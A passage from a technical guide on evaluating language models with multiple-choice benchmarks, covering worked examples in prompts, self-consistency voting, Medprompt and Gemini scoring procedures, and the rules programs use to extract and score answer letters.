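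$$\frac{(1-s)\,u}{s+(1-s)\,u}$$

If unsound explanations reach the right answer only by lucky guesses among four options ($u = 0.25$), the filter cuts their share from 10% to about 3% on easy questions ($s = 0.9$) and from 60% to 27% on hard ones ($s = 0.4$). If the model often recognises the right option without knowing why it is right, $u$ is higher. At $u = 0.5$, 43% of the surviving explanations for hard questions are unsound. The filter is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where an evaluator is also least able to spot a mistake.

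According to GPT-4's explanation of the runner's case, for example, the main muscle for exhaling is not among the options, but the pectoralis minor could help because, with the shoulder blade fixed, it can pull the ribs down during exhalation. The muscle actually pulls the ribs up, and pulling them down would make things worse for a patient whose ribs cannot rise. The explanation still passes the filter because it ends on C, and Nori and colleagues present it as suitable for use in a prompt.

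They also shuffled the options of each training question several times and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each order. An evaluator could make the filter stricter by requiring the right answer for every order. Random guessing among four options would pass three shuffles only once in 64 attempts. But shuffling would not filter out a consistent error, such as a model always choosing the option that says the pectoralis minor pulls the ribs down.

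*KMMLU* (2024), a Korean exam benchmark modelled on MMLU, added human review to explanations written by models. GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, each wrote explanations using two kinds of prompt, one of which let the model search the web. Ten samples for each combination of model and prompt gave 40 explanations per question. A program picked four, favouring long ones with little repetition, and the researchers chose the best of these and corrected it where necessary. Two people worked on each question. This produced 225 examples, five for each of 45 subjects. Length is a poor sign of accuracy, and the researchers were not specialists in all 45 subjects, but a reader with a textbook could still catch some factual mistakes.

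How much such a mistake matters depends on the purpose. GPT-4's explanations raised its score even if some were wrong, and Boshi Wang's results suggest that models can tolerate invalid steps. Flawed examples are a more serious problem if the evaluator also plans to judge the quality of the model's reasoning, as a medical expert did when annotating InstructGPT's explanations for Liévin and colleagues. The evaluator would then mark the model down for a style of reasoning that the prompt had demonstrated.

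### Fixed examples or similar ones

The Med-PaLM prompts use the same examples for every question in a test. Medprompt picks new ones each time. A small model first converts every training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for questions with similar meanings. For a test question with embedding $v_Q$, a program then finds the five training questions whose embeddings $v_q$ have the highest cosine similarity to it:

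$$\cos(v_q, v_Q) = \frac{\langle v_q, v_Q \rangle}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_Q\|}$$

It puts these questions in the prompt with GPT-4's explanations, starting with the most similar. The question about the boy with leukaemia might then follow five about other patients with blood cancers, instead of questions about a runner and a man with back pain.

Choosing examples similar to the question seems to help modestly. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with fixed examples it had explained itself, and 90.2% with the full method, which adds similar examples and voting over shuffled options. Nori and colleagues attribute about 2.2 points of the gain to voting, which leaves roughly one point for similarity. This is a rough estimate, because the gain from each part depends on the order in which the researchers added them. Using 20 examples and 11 votes instead of five of each added another 0.4 points.

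On mathematics, newer models gain even less from careful selection. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* compared seven ways of choosing examples, including by similarity, variety or complexity, and at random. Most of the time, none beat a prompt without examples, and when the researchers varied the number of examples, the few gains were around 0.2 points. An example similar to the question can also mislead a model, as when a reasoning model copied a method that fitted the example but not the question.

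Selecting examples by similarity risks leakage. If the training set contains a near-copy of a test question, the program will find it and put it in the prompt with its answer. Five fixed examples could leak the answers to only a handful of test questions. Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark until the end, and GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on this part and 90.6% on the rest. This is good evidence that they had not tuned the method to questions they had already seen. The comparison would not detect near-copies in the training set, because those would raise scores equally on both parts.

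With similar examples, the score measures how well a model does when it has access to a library of solved exam questions. That may be the right thing to measure if users will have such a library, but the score is not comparable with one from five fixed examples.

The order of the examples can matter too, and Nori and colleagues describe sensitivity to it as common in language models. With fixed examples, the simplest check is to rerun a sample of questions with the examples in reverse order. Reordering would do little for the Med-PaLM 2 set, because the answer is D in four of the five cases that could come last.

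How an explanation proceeds might also matter. *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs* (Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt that builds up to a diagnosis gradually, as a doctor does when new information comes in. This prompt did better than Liévin and colleagues' five-example prompt on a version of MedQA without options. That is only weak evidence that it would do better on ordinary MedQA, where a model can also work backwards from the options.

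### Examples or no examples

Sprague and colleagues ran chain-of-thought prompts both with and without examples on ten of their models. They concluded that examples rarely change which tests benefit from chain of thought. Averaging their results over the ten models shows where examples changed the score itself:

| Test | Number of examples | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
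| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| StrategyQA | 6 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Law school admission test, reading comprehension | 3 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| ContextHub, harder deduction | 3 | 48.5 | 66.5 |

ContextHub, a set of logic problems, is the exception. Three examples raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on it from 45.0% to 90.2%. The possible answers are "true", "false" and "neither", and the examples probably showed when "neither" applies. The team-assignment stories, on which one example raised the same model's score by about 40 points, seem similar. When to answer "maybe" on PubMedQA could also be unclear, so three examples that all answer "no" are an especially poor choice there.

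On the reading-comprehension test, most of the loss came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose scores each dropped by about ten points. Three extra passages make the prompt long, and small models may have trouble using the right one.

Examples also help direct answering. On MMLU, they raised the ten models' average score by 2.2 points for direct answers and 1.4 points for chain of thought, so the apparent gain from reasoning shrank from 3.3 points to 2.5. An evaluator who compares chain of thought with examples to direct answering without them will attribute some of the gain from the examples to the reasoning.

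Adding examples to a prompt can change which questions a model gets wrong even when its average score barely changes. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Anyone who studies which questions a model fails should expect the list to change with the examples.

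For an ordinary model from 2024 or later, a clear instruction usually does nearly as well as a set of worked examples, which can contain factual errors. Examples are worth writing when the answer categories need explaining or when the results must be comparable with older ones that used them.

### Checking the examples before a run

Here is the runner's explanation rewritten to follow the Med-PaLM 2 instruction:

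> Explanation: The patient's fourth and fifth ribs on the right have stuck in the lowered position and do not rise when he breathes in. A direct method moves them towards the position they resist, so the muscle has to pull these ribs up. The pectoralis minor runs from ribs 3 to 5 to the shoulder blade and raises the ribs when the shoulder blade stays still. The anterior scalene acts on the first rib, and the other two muscles act on the lowest ribs.
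>
> Answer: (C)

The revised explanation opens with a summary, leaves out the sources and gives the reason that the original skipped. It no longer contradicts the instruction, but it is unclear whether it would raise a score.

Before a run, an evaluator should go through the whole set:

- **Source of the questions.** Take examples from the training or development questions, never from the test. Search the test for near-copies, especially if a program picks the examples by similarity.
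- **Letters.** Reorder the options so that the right answers cover every letter, with no letter far ahead. For "yes", "no" and "maybe", include at least one of each. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) drew its examples at random but in equal numbers, such as four "yes" and four "no".
- **Instruction.** Read each explanation against the instruction. If the model should start with a summary, every explanation should start with one.
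- **Sources and tools.** Delete any mention of looking something up, unless the model can do so during the test.
- **Reasoning.** Have someone who knows the subject check every step, including in explanations that reached the right letter. The explanation should use the finding that decides the question and rule out the most tempting wrong option.
- **Last line.** End every example with the answer in exactly the form that the marking program expects.
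- **Comparison.** Run a sample of questions without the examples. If the score is the same, leave them out.

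## Sampling several answers and voting

An evaluator who generates one chain of thought per question scores only one sample of the reasoning the model might have produced. Self-consistency samples many chains and selects the most common final answer. This usually raises the average score by a few points and multiplies the compute by the number of chains. It also makes a model more likely to miss the questions it already tends to get wrong.

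### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google. For a multiple-choice test, it works like this:

1. Write one chain-of-thought prompt and use it for every sample.
2. Set the temperature above zero. At zero, the model writes nearly the same chain each time and there is nothing to count. Wang's team used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
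3. Sample the chains independently. Wang's team took 40 per question, and later medical studies took 5 or 11.
4. Extract the letter from each chain.
5. Choose the most frequent letter.
6. Break any tie by a rule fixed in advance that does not use the answer key.

If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the extracted letters, the final answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Most papers call this a majority vote, but a plurality is enough. With four options, five votes out of 11 can win.

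Voting needs a rule for chains without a readable letter and a rule for ties. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drops unreadable chains before the count and breaks ties alphabetically. With 64 samples per question, switching to random tie-breaking changed accuracy only in the third decimal place. Ties are more common with five samples, where a 2–2–1 split is possible, and an alphabetical rule would favour A, so a random choice is safer. An odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are two options.

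A vote over 40 chains raised PaLM's accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra test AQuA, from 85.2% to 88.7% on ARC-Challenge and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. The baseline was a single greedy chain with the same worked examples, so these gains come from sampling and voting alone. Wang and colleagues reason that several correct chains can reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. They found that weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, did no better than a plain count because the probabilities were nearly equal.

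### Eleven samples and two options

Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability $p$ on each sample. A vote over 11 samples is right when at least six of them are:

$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j} p^{j}(1-p)^{11-j}$$

For $p = 0.6$ this gives about 75%, and for $p = 0.4$ about 25%. With 41 samples the figures are about 90% and 10%. Voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If half the questions on a test had $p = 0.6$ and half had $p = 0.4$, the average score would be 50% with or without voting, even though voting would change the chance of a right answer on every question.

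With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets about 23% and the right answer wins when many answers are sampled, but it loses if one wrong option gets 50%. The guide also states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, which is true only for questions where the right answer is the model's most likely answer.

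On hard tests, voting may help on only a minority of questions. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models not trained to reason. For Qwen 2.5 7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, yet the average score rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama 3 8B, voting lowered the chance on 65.7% of the questions, and the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. Many of the losses were small, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

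A single-chain score estimates how often the model is right. A score from a large vote approximates the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. The voted score is often higher, but it can miss an ability that a safety evaluator is looking for. If a model answers a dangerous question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, it will nearly always fail under a large vote, although a user who asked a few times would probably see the right answer.

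### What the Flan-PaLM gain contains

The best-known early medical result came from Singhal and colleagues, who sampled 11 chains per question from Flan-PaLM in 2022. They compared the vote with one direct answer, so the difference combines the effect of reasoning with that of voting. Their separate scores for a single chain make it possible to split the two:

| Benchmark | One direct answer | Vote over 11 chains | Change from reasoning | Change from voting |
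|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 67.6 | 0.0 | +7.3 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 57.6 | −2.9 | +4.0 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 75.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

On MedQA, accuracy improved only after the researchers added voting. On MedMCQA, chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered accuracy, and voting made up the loss. These estimates of the separate effects of reasoning and voting are approximate, since the direct and chain-of-thought prompts for MedQA also used different example questions.

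Singhal and colleagues did not expect the drop on PubMedQA and offer no explanation. The part of the drop that came with voting was ten questions out of 500, so it may be chance. The model may also tend to answer "yes" or "no" when the right answer is "maybe", in which case voting would remove the occasional correct "maybe".

### Ensemble refinement

A vote uses only the final letter of each chain. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried to use the explanations as well, with a method for Med-PaLM 2 that they called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 chains of thought for a question. The evaluator then puts all 11 into a new prompt, after the original examples and the question, and asks for a refined explanation and answer. The model repeats this second stage 33 times, and the most frequent of the 33 answers is final. In principle, one chain with a convincing argument can outweigh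 several with poor ones.

| Benchmark | Direct, few-shot | Vote over 11 chains | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| MedMCQA | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| PubMedQA | 79.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| MMLU anatomy | 77.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

Refinement beat the plain vote on most tests, but it used 44 outputs per question instead of 11, and many of those outputs came from a much longer prompt. There was no plain vote over 44 chains for comparison, so it is unclear how much the refining itself contributed. The 1.7-point difference on MedQA is about 22 questions, and the 4.4-point difference on anatomy is only six.

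On PubMedQA, neither method recovered what the model lost by reasoning, so Google dropped the chain of thought. Med-PaLM 2 then scored 79.8% on a single run and 81.8% with 11 votes, using the prompt that defines "yes", "no" and "maybe" and three randomly chosen examples without explanations. Voting should add little to direct answers, so the extra two points may be luck. If Google drew new examples for each vote, the change of examples could also have provided the variety that normally comes from reasoning.

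The often-quoted MedQA score of 86.5% came from a version of Med-PaLM 2 that Google fine-tuned on MedQA alone. The general version scored 85.4%.

### Medprompt and shuffled options

Six months later, Microsoft's Medprompt reached 90.2% on MedQA with GPT-4, using five outputs per question instead of 44. Nori and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with examples similar to the question and explanations it had written, and they shuffled the options before sampling each answer for the vote.

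Shuffling the options between samples helps because a model may pick one position more often than the others, whichever option is there. Suppose a model picks D 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time on questions it cannot answer. If the order stays fixed, a vote over many samples settles on whichever option is D. If the order changes at random, each option is in position D a quarter of the time and the preference cancels out. Shuffling also makes the chains more varied than temperature alone does. The evaluator has to convert each letter back to its option before counting, because cytogenetics in the leukaemia question might be B in one sample and D in the next.

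To see where the score came from, the researchers added the parts one at a time:

| Part of Medprompt | Gain on MedQA, in points |
|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2.2 |
| Chain of thought in those examples | 3.4 |
| Vote over five shuffled samples | 2.2 |

Choosing similar examples instead of random ones accounts for a smaller gain. The 2.2-point gain from voting combines the effects of extra samples and shuffling, so it doesn't show whether shuffling beats an ordinary vote. Voting might have added much less if it had been introduced first, before the model wrote any reasoning. Nori and colleagues note that averaging each part's contribution over every possible order (its Shapley value) would be sounder but would require many more runs.

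### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU. *Gemini* (2023), the accompanying report, describes a procedure called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 chains, and if the share that agree on an answer is above a threshold, that answer counts. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the model's greedy answer. Google chose the threshold for each model using separate validation questions.

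| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| Vote or greedy answer, depending on agreement | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 was level with Gemini Ultra on greedy answers, ahead by about two points on the plain vote, and behind by nearly three points under the procedure that Google had devised. All three comparisons are legitimate, but a headline with one number per model doesn't show that the ranking depends on which comparison is used.

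The router can only choose between the model's majority-vote answer and its greedy answer. To raise accuracy from 85.0% to 90.0%, it must have replaced a wrong vote with a right greedy answer on at least 5% of all questions, which is a third of those the vote got wrong. The same procedure did not improve GPT-4's accuracy.

Microsoft responded with a modified Medprompt for GPT-4 and reported the highest score yet on the complete MMLU. The lead had changed again through prompting and sampling, without a new model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that the whole effort, from exploring prompts to computing the scores, took just a couple of days.

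### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that give the winning answer is also a rough measure of confidence, and it can be calculated without access to the model's probabilities. Singhal and colleagues tested this on MedQA with 41 chains per question. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, Flan-PaLM's accuracy on the rest was 82.5%.

That leaves about 700 of the 1,273 questions. If the overall accuracy with 41 chains was close to the 67.6% with 11, about half of the withheld answers were right. Low agreement therefore marked questions where the model was unreliable, which would help a hospital that could pass those cases to a doctor. The 82.5% isn't comparable with an ordinary MedQA score, because the model didn't have to answer the hard questions.

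Agreement was a much worse guide on GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna grouped the questions by how many of the 64 samples agreed:

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen 2.5 7B, winning answer right | Llama 3 8B, winning answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong nearly half the time. Llama's most consistent answers were no more accurate than its least consistent ones. The groups are small, with 35 to 84 questions each, and Llama scores close to chance on GPQA overall. The benchmark's wrong options are meant to be plausible, so many samples may contain the same wrong answer, but Bahuguna treats the cause as unknown.

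Stronger models also make consistent mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the same question. High agreement can still mean that an answer is probably right, since most answers are, but it does not rule out an error.

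The probability of the final letter is even less useful for choosing between samples. When one of Qwen's chains ended in a different letter from the one that won the vote, the model still typically favored that chain's letter over the next-best option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. The chain seems to determine the answer before the model writes the letter, so a better signal would have to come from the reasoning itself.

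### Restarting a chain partway

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (May 2026) found such a signal in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut each chain off after three-quarters of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five open reasoning models on all four mathematics and science tests. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the rewritten endings reproduced 66.0% of correct answers but only 22.3% of wrong ones. The gap was narrower for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same problems, at 45.0% and 37.5%.

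The method counts each original chain and its new ending together as one vote. If both reach the same answer, that answer gets full weight. If they differ, both answers get the same smaller weight.

With only two possible answers, the chains that change their minds cancel out, and the result depends on the ones that don't. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first chain is right, $r_C$ the rate at which correct answers come back and $r_W$ the rate for wrong ones. With enough samples, the right answer wins if $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, which is the same as

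$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

An ordinary vote needs $\pi$ above 50%. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, this one needs only about 25%, so it could get the 40% question in the earlier example right. But real rates differ between questions, and a question with a tempting wrong answer may have a high $r_W$.

Prefix consistency matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. Iwase's team did not test it on standard lettered exams. With four options, a wrong chain can return to the same letter by luck more easily than it can return to the same number on a numeric question, so repeating an answer may be weaker evidence that it is correct. The evaluator also has to give the model its own unfinished reasoning to continue, which is impossible when a developer hides that reasoning or supplies only a summary.

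### What voting adds now, and what it costs

For reasoning models, the latest detailed evidence on multiple-choice voting is still the 2024 study of o1-preview, in which a vote over shuffled runs helped on every medical benchmark. Nori and colleagues also compared the cost of answering all 1,273 MedQA questions at that year's prices:

| Method | Accuracy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 88% | $5 |
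| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | 96% | $500 |

Each four-point gain cost ten times as much as the one before. o1-preview already scored 96.0% with a simple prompt, so voting itself seems to have added very little on this test.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found small gains with Gemini 2.5 models on questions without lettered options. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, twenty samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. On a mathematics test, fifteen samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times the tokens. Loo also reports a slight decline for Flash-Lite beyond 15 samples and attributes it to noise from the extra chains. The question set is too small to establish that, and the final answer was chosen by another model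 rather than by vote. Still, voting can clearly add little when a model is already right 98% of the time.

Voting can improve accuracy more on hard questions, but those questions also produce the longest chains of thought. Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA experiment with reasoning models on paid hosting and gave up. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 finished with an answer only 65% of the time. At that limit, 64 samples for each of 198 questions could use 208 million tokens.

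An evaluator can use fewer samples by stopping early when the first ones agree. Bahuguna took eight samples per question from Qwen, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. This reduced the average number of samples to about 40, with an accuracy of 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when every question got 64 samples. Loo cites an earlier method of this kind that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

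Voting differs from running a test five times and averaging the scores, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Averaging gives a less noisy estimate of single-run accuracy but doesn't raise the expected score, while voting measures the accuracy of a system that answers each question five times. An evaluator who already has the five runs can calculate both scores without running the model again. The average is the fair score to compare with other single-answer results, and the voting score is relevant if users will also sample several answers.

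## Reading off the letter and scoring it

A program has to turn each response into a single letter before an evaluator can score one chain of thought or take a vote over many. This is easy with direct answering, where the response is often just the letter. With chain of thought, the letter is somewhere in a few hundred words that may mention every option, and the wrong extraction rule can make a good model score worse than random guessing.

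### Six ways to get a letter

| Method | What the evaluator does | Does it work with chain of thought? |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token | Only once the reasoning is in the prompt |
| First character | Takes the first character of the response | No |
| Pattern matching | Searches the text for a phrase such as "Answer: B" | Yes, if the model writes the phrase |
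| Second request | Puts the reasoning into a new prompt and asks for the letter | Yes |
| Forced letter | Blocks every token except the valid letters | Yes, after the reasoning |
| Model as reader | Has another model report which letter the response chose | Yes |

Comparing probabilities always gives an answer. For a question $q$ and reasoning $r$, the evaluator takes

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid q, r)$$

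and leaves $r$ empty for direct answering. This is convenient, but it can badly understate what a chat model knows. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared it with written answers from 36 open models. Average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9% when they appended each candidate answer to the prompt and took the most probable one. It was 59.4% when the models wrote only a final answer line, and 62.0% when they could reason before that line. Most of the difference therefore came from letting the models write an answer at all.

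The second request, which asks the model for the answer letter, is the second stage of the prompt from Kojima and colleagues. It adds a call and requires the reasoning text, which some developers withhold.

With greedy decoding, forcing the model to output a letter gives the same result as the formula above with the reasoning filled in. It also produces a letter when the reasoning breaks off halfway or the model declines to answer, so guesses are recorded the same way as considered choices.

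Pattern matching usually tries several patterns in sequence. According to *ABCD* (2026), the MMLU-Pro program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If the explicit patterns fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. This is risky with ten options because a response that ends "I cannot tell" would count as a choice of option I. In the paper's tests, a similar first pattern extracted answers from more than 95% of most models' outputs, but from only 70% to 80% of the outputs of two DeepSeek models.

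Sprague and colleagues adapted their extraction program for each dataset and model to keep the share of unreadable answers low. This is sensible as long as the evaluator takes equal care with the direct answers and the chains of thought.

### Scoring reasoning by its first character

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured what happens when the prompt and the scoring rule do not match. They gave five small models the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions under five prompts. Four prompts led straight to an answer: a plain request for the letter, a version with the instruction before the question, one with three solved examples, and one that ended "The answer is:". The fifth told the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

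They scored every response by its first character, then rescored the chains of thought in two other ways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Four other prompts, average | Chain of thought, first character | Chain of thought, pattern | Chain of thought, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
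| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Average | 79.6 | 14.2 | 75.5 | 80.8 |

Under the first-character rule, chain of thought appeared to cut each model's accuracy by 72% to 88%, and all five models fell below the 25% chance level. The responses typically began with a word such as "The", "Looking" or "First", so the program found T, L or F where it expected a letter from A to D. Its fallback searched for a line containing only a letter, but most models had put the letter inside a sentence. Some of the remaining 14% was probably luck, since a response that opens with "Based on" counts as B.

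The pattern repair searched the models' stored text for phrases such as "Final answer: B" and "the correct answer is B", then for a lone letter in the last 150 characters. If it found neither, it fell back on the first character. For the forced-letter repair, Karmakar and Chatterjee added "Final answer:" after each chain and let the model produce only A, B, C or D. Neither repair changed more than 14 of a model's 500 answers from right to wrong.

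The repairs recovered an average of 93.8% and 102.7% of the lost accuracy. A figure above 100% means chain of thought scored higher than the average of the other four prompts. The choice between two reasonable rules can therefore change the conclusion. Under pattern matching, chain of thought lowered these models' accuracy by about four points, but with a forced letter, it raised accuracy by about one.

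### The Qwen case

Qwen accounts for about 70% of the difference between the two repairs. Its forced-letter score was 18.6 points (93 of 500 questions) higher than its pattern score. For each of the other four models, the two scores differed by between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

Karmakar and Chatterjee capped each chain at 256 tokens. On a minority of questions, Qwen kept repeating a letter ("B. B. B.") or ran out of tokens before it finished. Pattern matching then extracted an early repeated letter instead of the answer the chain was leading to. The forced-letter method avoided this by prompting the model for a new letter and ignoring any already in the text.

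Qwen scored 89.6% with the forced letter and 89.7% when it answered without reasoning, so the forced-letter score does not show that its reasoning was sound. If a chain breaks off early, the question is still in the model's context, and the model can answer much as it would have without reasoning. The forced letter is then partly a direct answer, even though the evaluator records it as chain of thought. Raising the token limit and rerunning the truncated questions is better than forcing a letter.

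### Four responses under two rules

Here are four invented responses to the leukaemia question, whose correct answer is B (cytogenetics). The marker rule takes the last lone letter that directly follows "Answer:". The last-letter rule takes the last lone capital from A to D anywhere in the text.

| Response | Marker rule | Last-letter rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The translocation carries a poor prognosis. Answer: B" | B, right | B, right |
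| "Answer: B. The translocation matters more than his age, option A." | B, right | A, wrong |
| "Children of nine usually do well, so A is unlikely. As for B," (cut off) | unreadable | B, right |
| "The translocation decides it. Answer: Cytogenetics" | unreadable | unreadable |

Both rules mark two of the four responses as right, but not the same two. A person would mark three as right and record no answer for the cut-off response. The last-letter rule records an answer for that response even though the model never gave one.

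Published rules differ on how to handle a response that contains two letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) takes the last option letter after a word for "answer", which suits a model that corrects itself. The program in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) returns an error if it finds several candidates or conflicting signals, which avoids false readings but leaves more responses with no extracted answer.

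The fourth response can also produce a wrong letter. One of the patterns in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts any capital from A to J after "Answer:", without checking that the letter stands alone, so it would extract C from "Answer: Cytogenetics". Similarly, a pattern in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), as printed, would extract I from the "is" in "answer is B". This probably does little damage, because the researchers also have GPT-4o mini read every response and use the pattern only if the model returns nothing.

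### Finding the answer and still marking it wrong

A score can be wrong even when extraction succeeds. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked models to end with "Final answer: X", took everything after the colon, and checked whether it exactly matched the correct letter. They then compared the results with the verdicts of a large model that was given the question, the response and the correct answer. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

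On multiple-choice tests, exact matching lowered Qwen 3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points but did not lower Gemma 3 27B's. Only 0.5 of those points came from responses without the required phrase. The other 23.3 came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match, probably because the model had added formatting or the text of the option after the letter. Although its answers were no worse, Qwen 3 32B fell about 18 places in a ranking of all 36 models.

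In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared methods for extracting a model's answer with human readings. They concluded that pattern matching often underestimates models' performance, and that language models used to extract answers also make systematic errors.

They also see a trade-off between strict answer formats, which make extraction easier, and free text, which leaves room to reason. Figures from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can mostly avoid this trade-off. On MMLU-Pro, models averaged 38.0% when they could write only the answer line, 42.6% with no required format, and 44.3% when they could reason freely before writing the answer line.

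### Using a model as the reader

A model reader can find the answer in a response that turns the question into a statement, such as "The feature that points most strongly to a bad outcome is cytogenetics". *xFinder* (2024) presents a model trained to extract answers in this and other forms. An ordinary chat model can also do this if it is large enough. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used models to judge MMLU answers, Qwen 3 14B agreed with the reference verdicts 98.6% of the time, but the 0.6-billion-parameter version agreed only 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. A small classifier they had trained for the task reached 98.5% with much less computation.

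To save money, some evaluators call the model only when the pattern finds nothing, as in *Promptception* (2025). This cannot correct cases where the pattern extracts the wrong letter. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used their classifier this way, agreement on multiple-choice tests rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%. It rose to 97.7% when the classifier judged every response.

Model judges can also be too generous. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model judge marked too many answers correct on a multilingual version of MMLU. After checking its verdicts by hand, the researchers returned to pattern matching, which could extract an answer from 98.5% of 345,600 responses. A sensible compromise is to have a model report only the letter, without seeing the correct answer, and let a program compare the two.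 The model then has less opportunity to excuse a wrong answer, though it might still solve the question itself when a response is unfinished.

### What to do with unreadable answers

Some responses will contain no readable letter under any rule. The evaluator can count them as wrong, replace them with random guesses or leave them out. Let $u$ be the unreadable share, $s$ the accuracy on the readable answers and $m$ the number of options. If $u$ is 10% and $s$ is 80%, the scores are:

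| Treatment | Expected score | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | $(1-u)s$ | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Random guess | $(1-u)s + u/m$ | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Excluded | $s$ | 80.0% | 80.0% |

*Promptception* counts unreadable answers as wrong, *ABCD* replaces them with a random option, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* excludes them. Those exclusions removed an average of 17% of the responses, because each response also needed a readable statement of confidence.

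Counting unreadable answers as wrong can push a score below chance, which is a useful warning. About 95% of the time, a model that guesses on 500 four-option questions will score within about four points of 25%. Scores of 10% to 20%, like those in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, therefore point to a fault in the scoring. Replacing unreadable answers with random guesses would hide the fault, because the score would move towards 25% as more answers became unreadable, and the model would seem not to know the answers.

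Scoring an unreadable response as a random guess can also give a model too little credit. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B gave no readable final line on 51.1% of GPQA questions, yet the judging model marked about 44% of those responses correct. For SmolLM2 135M, a tiny model whose responses were almost all unreadable, it marked 21% correct, which is close to chance.

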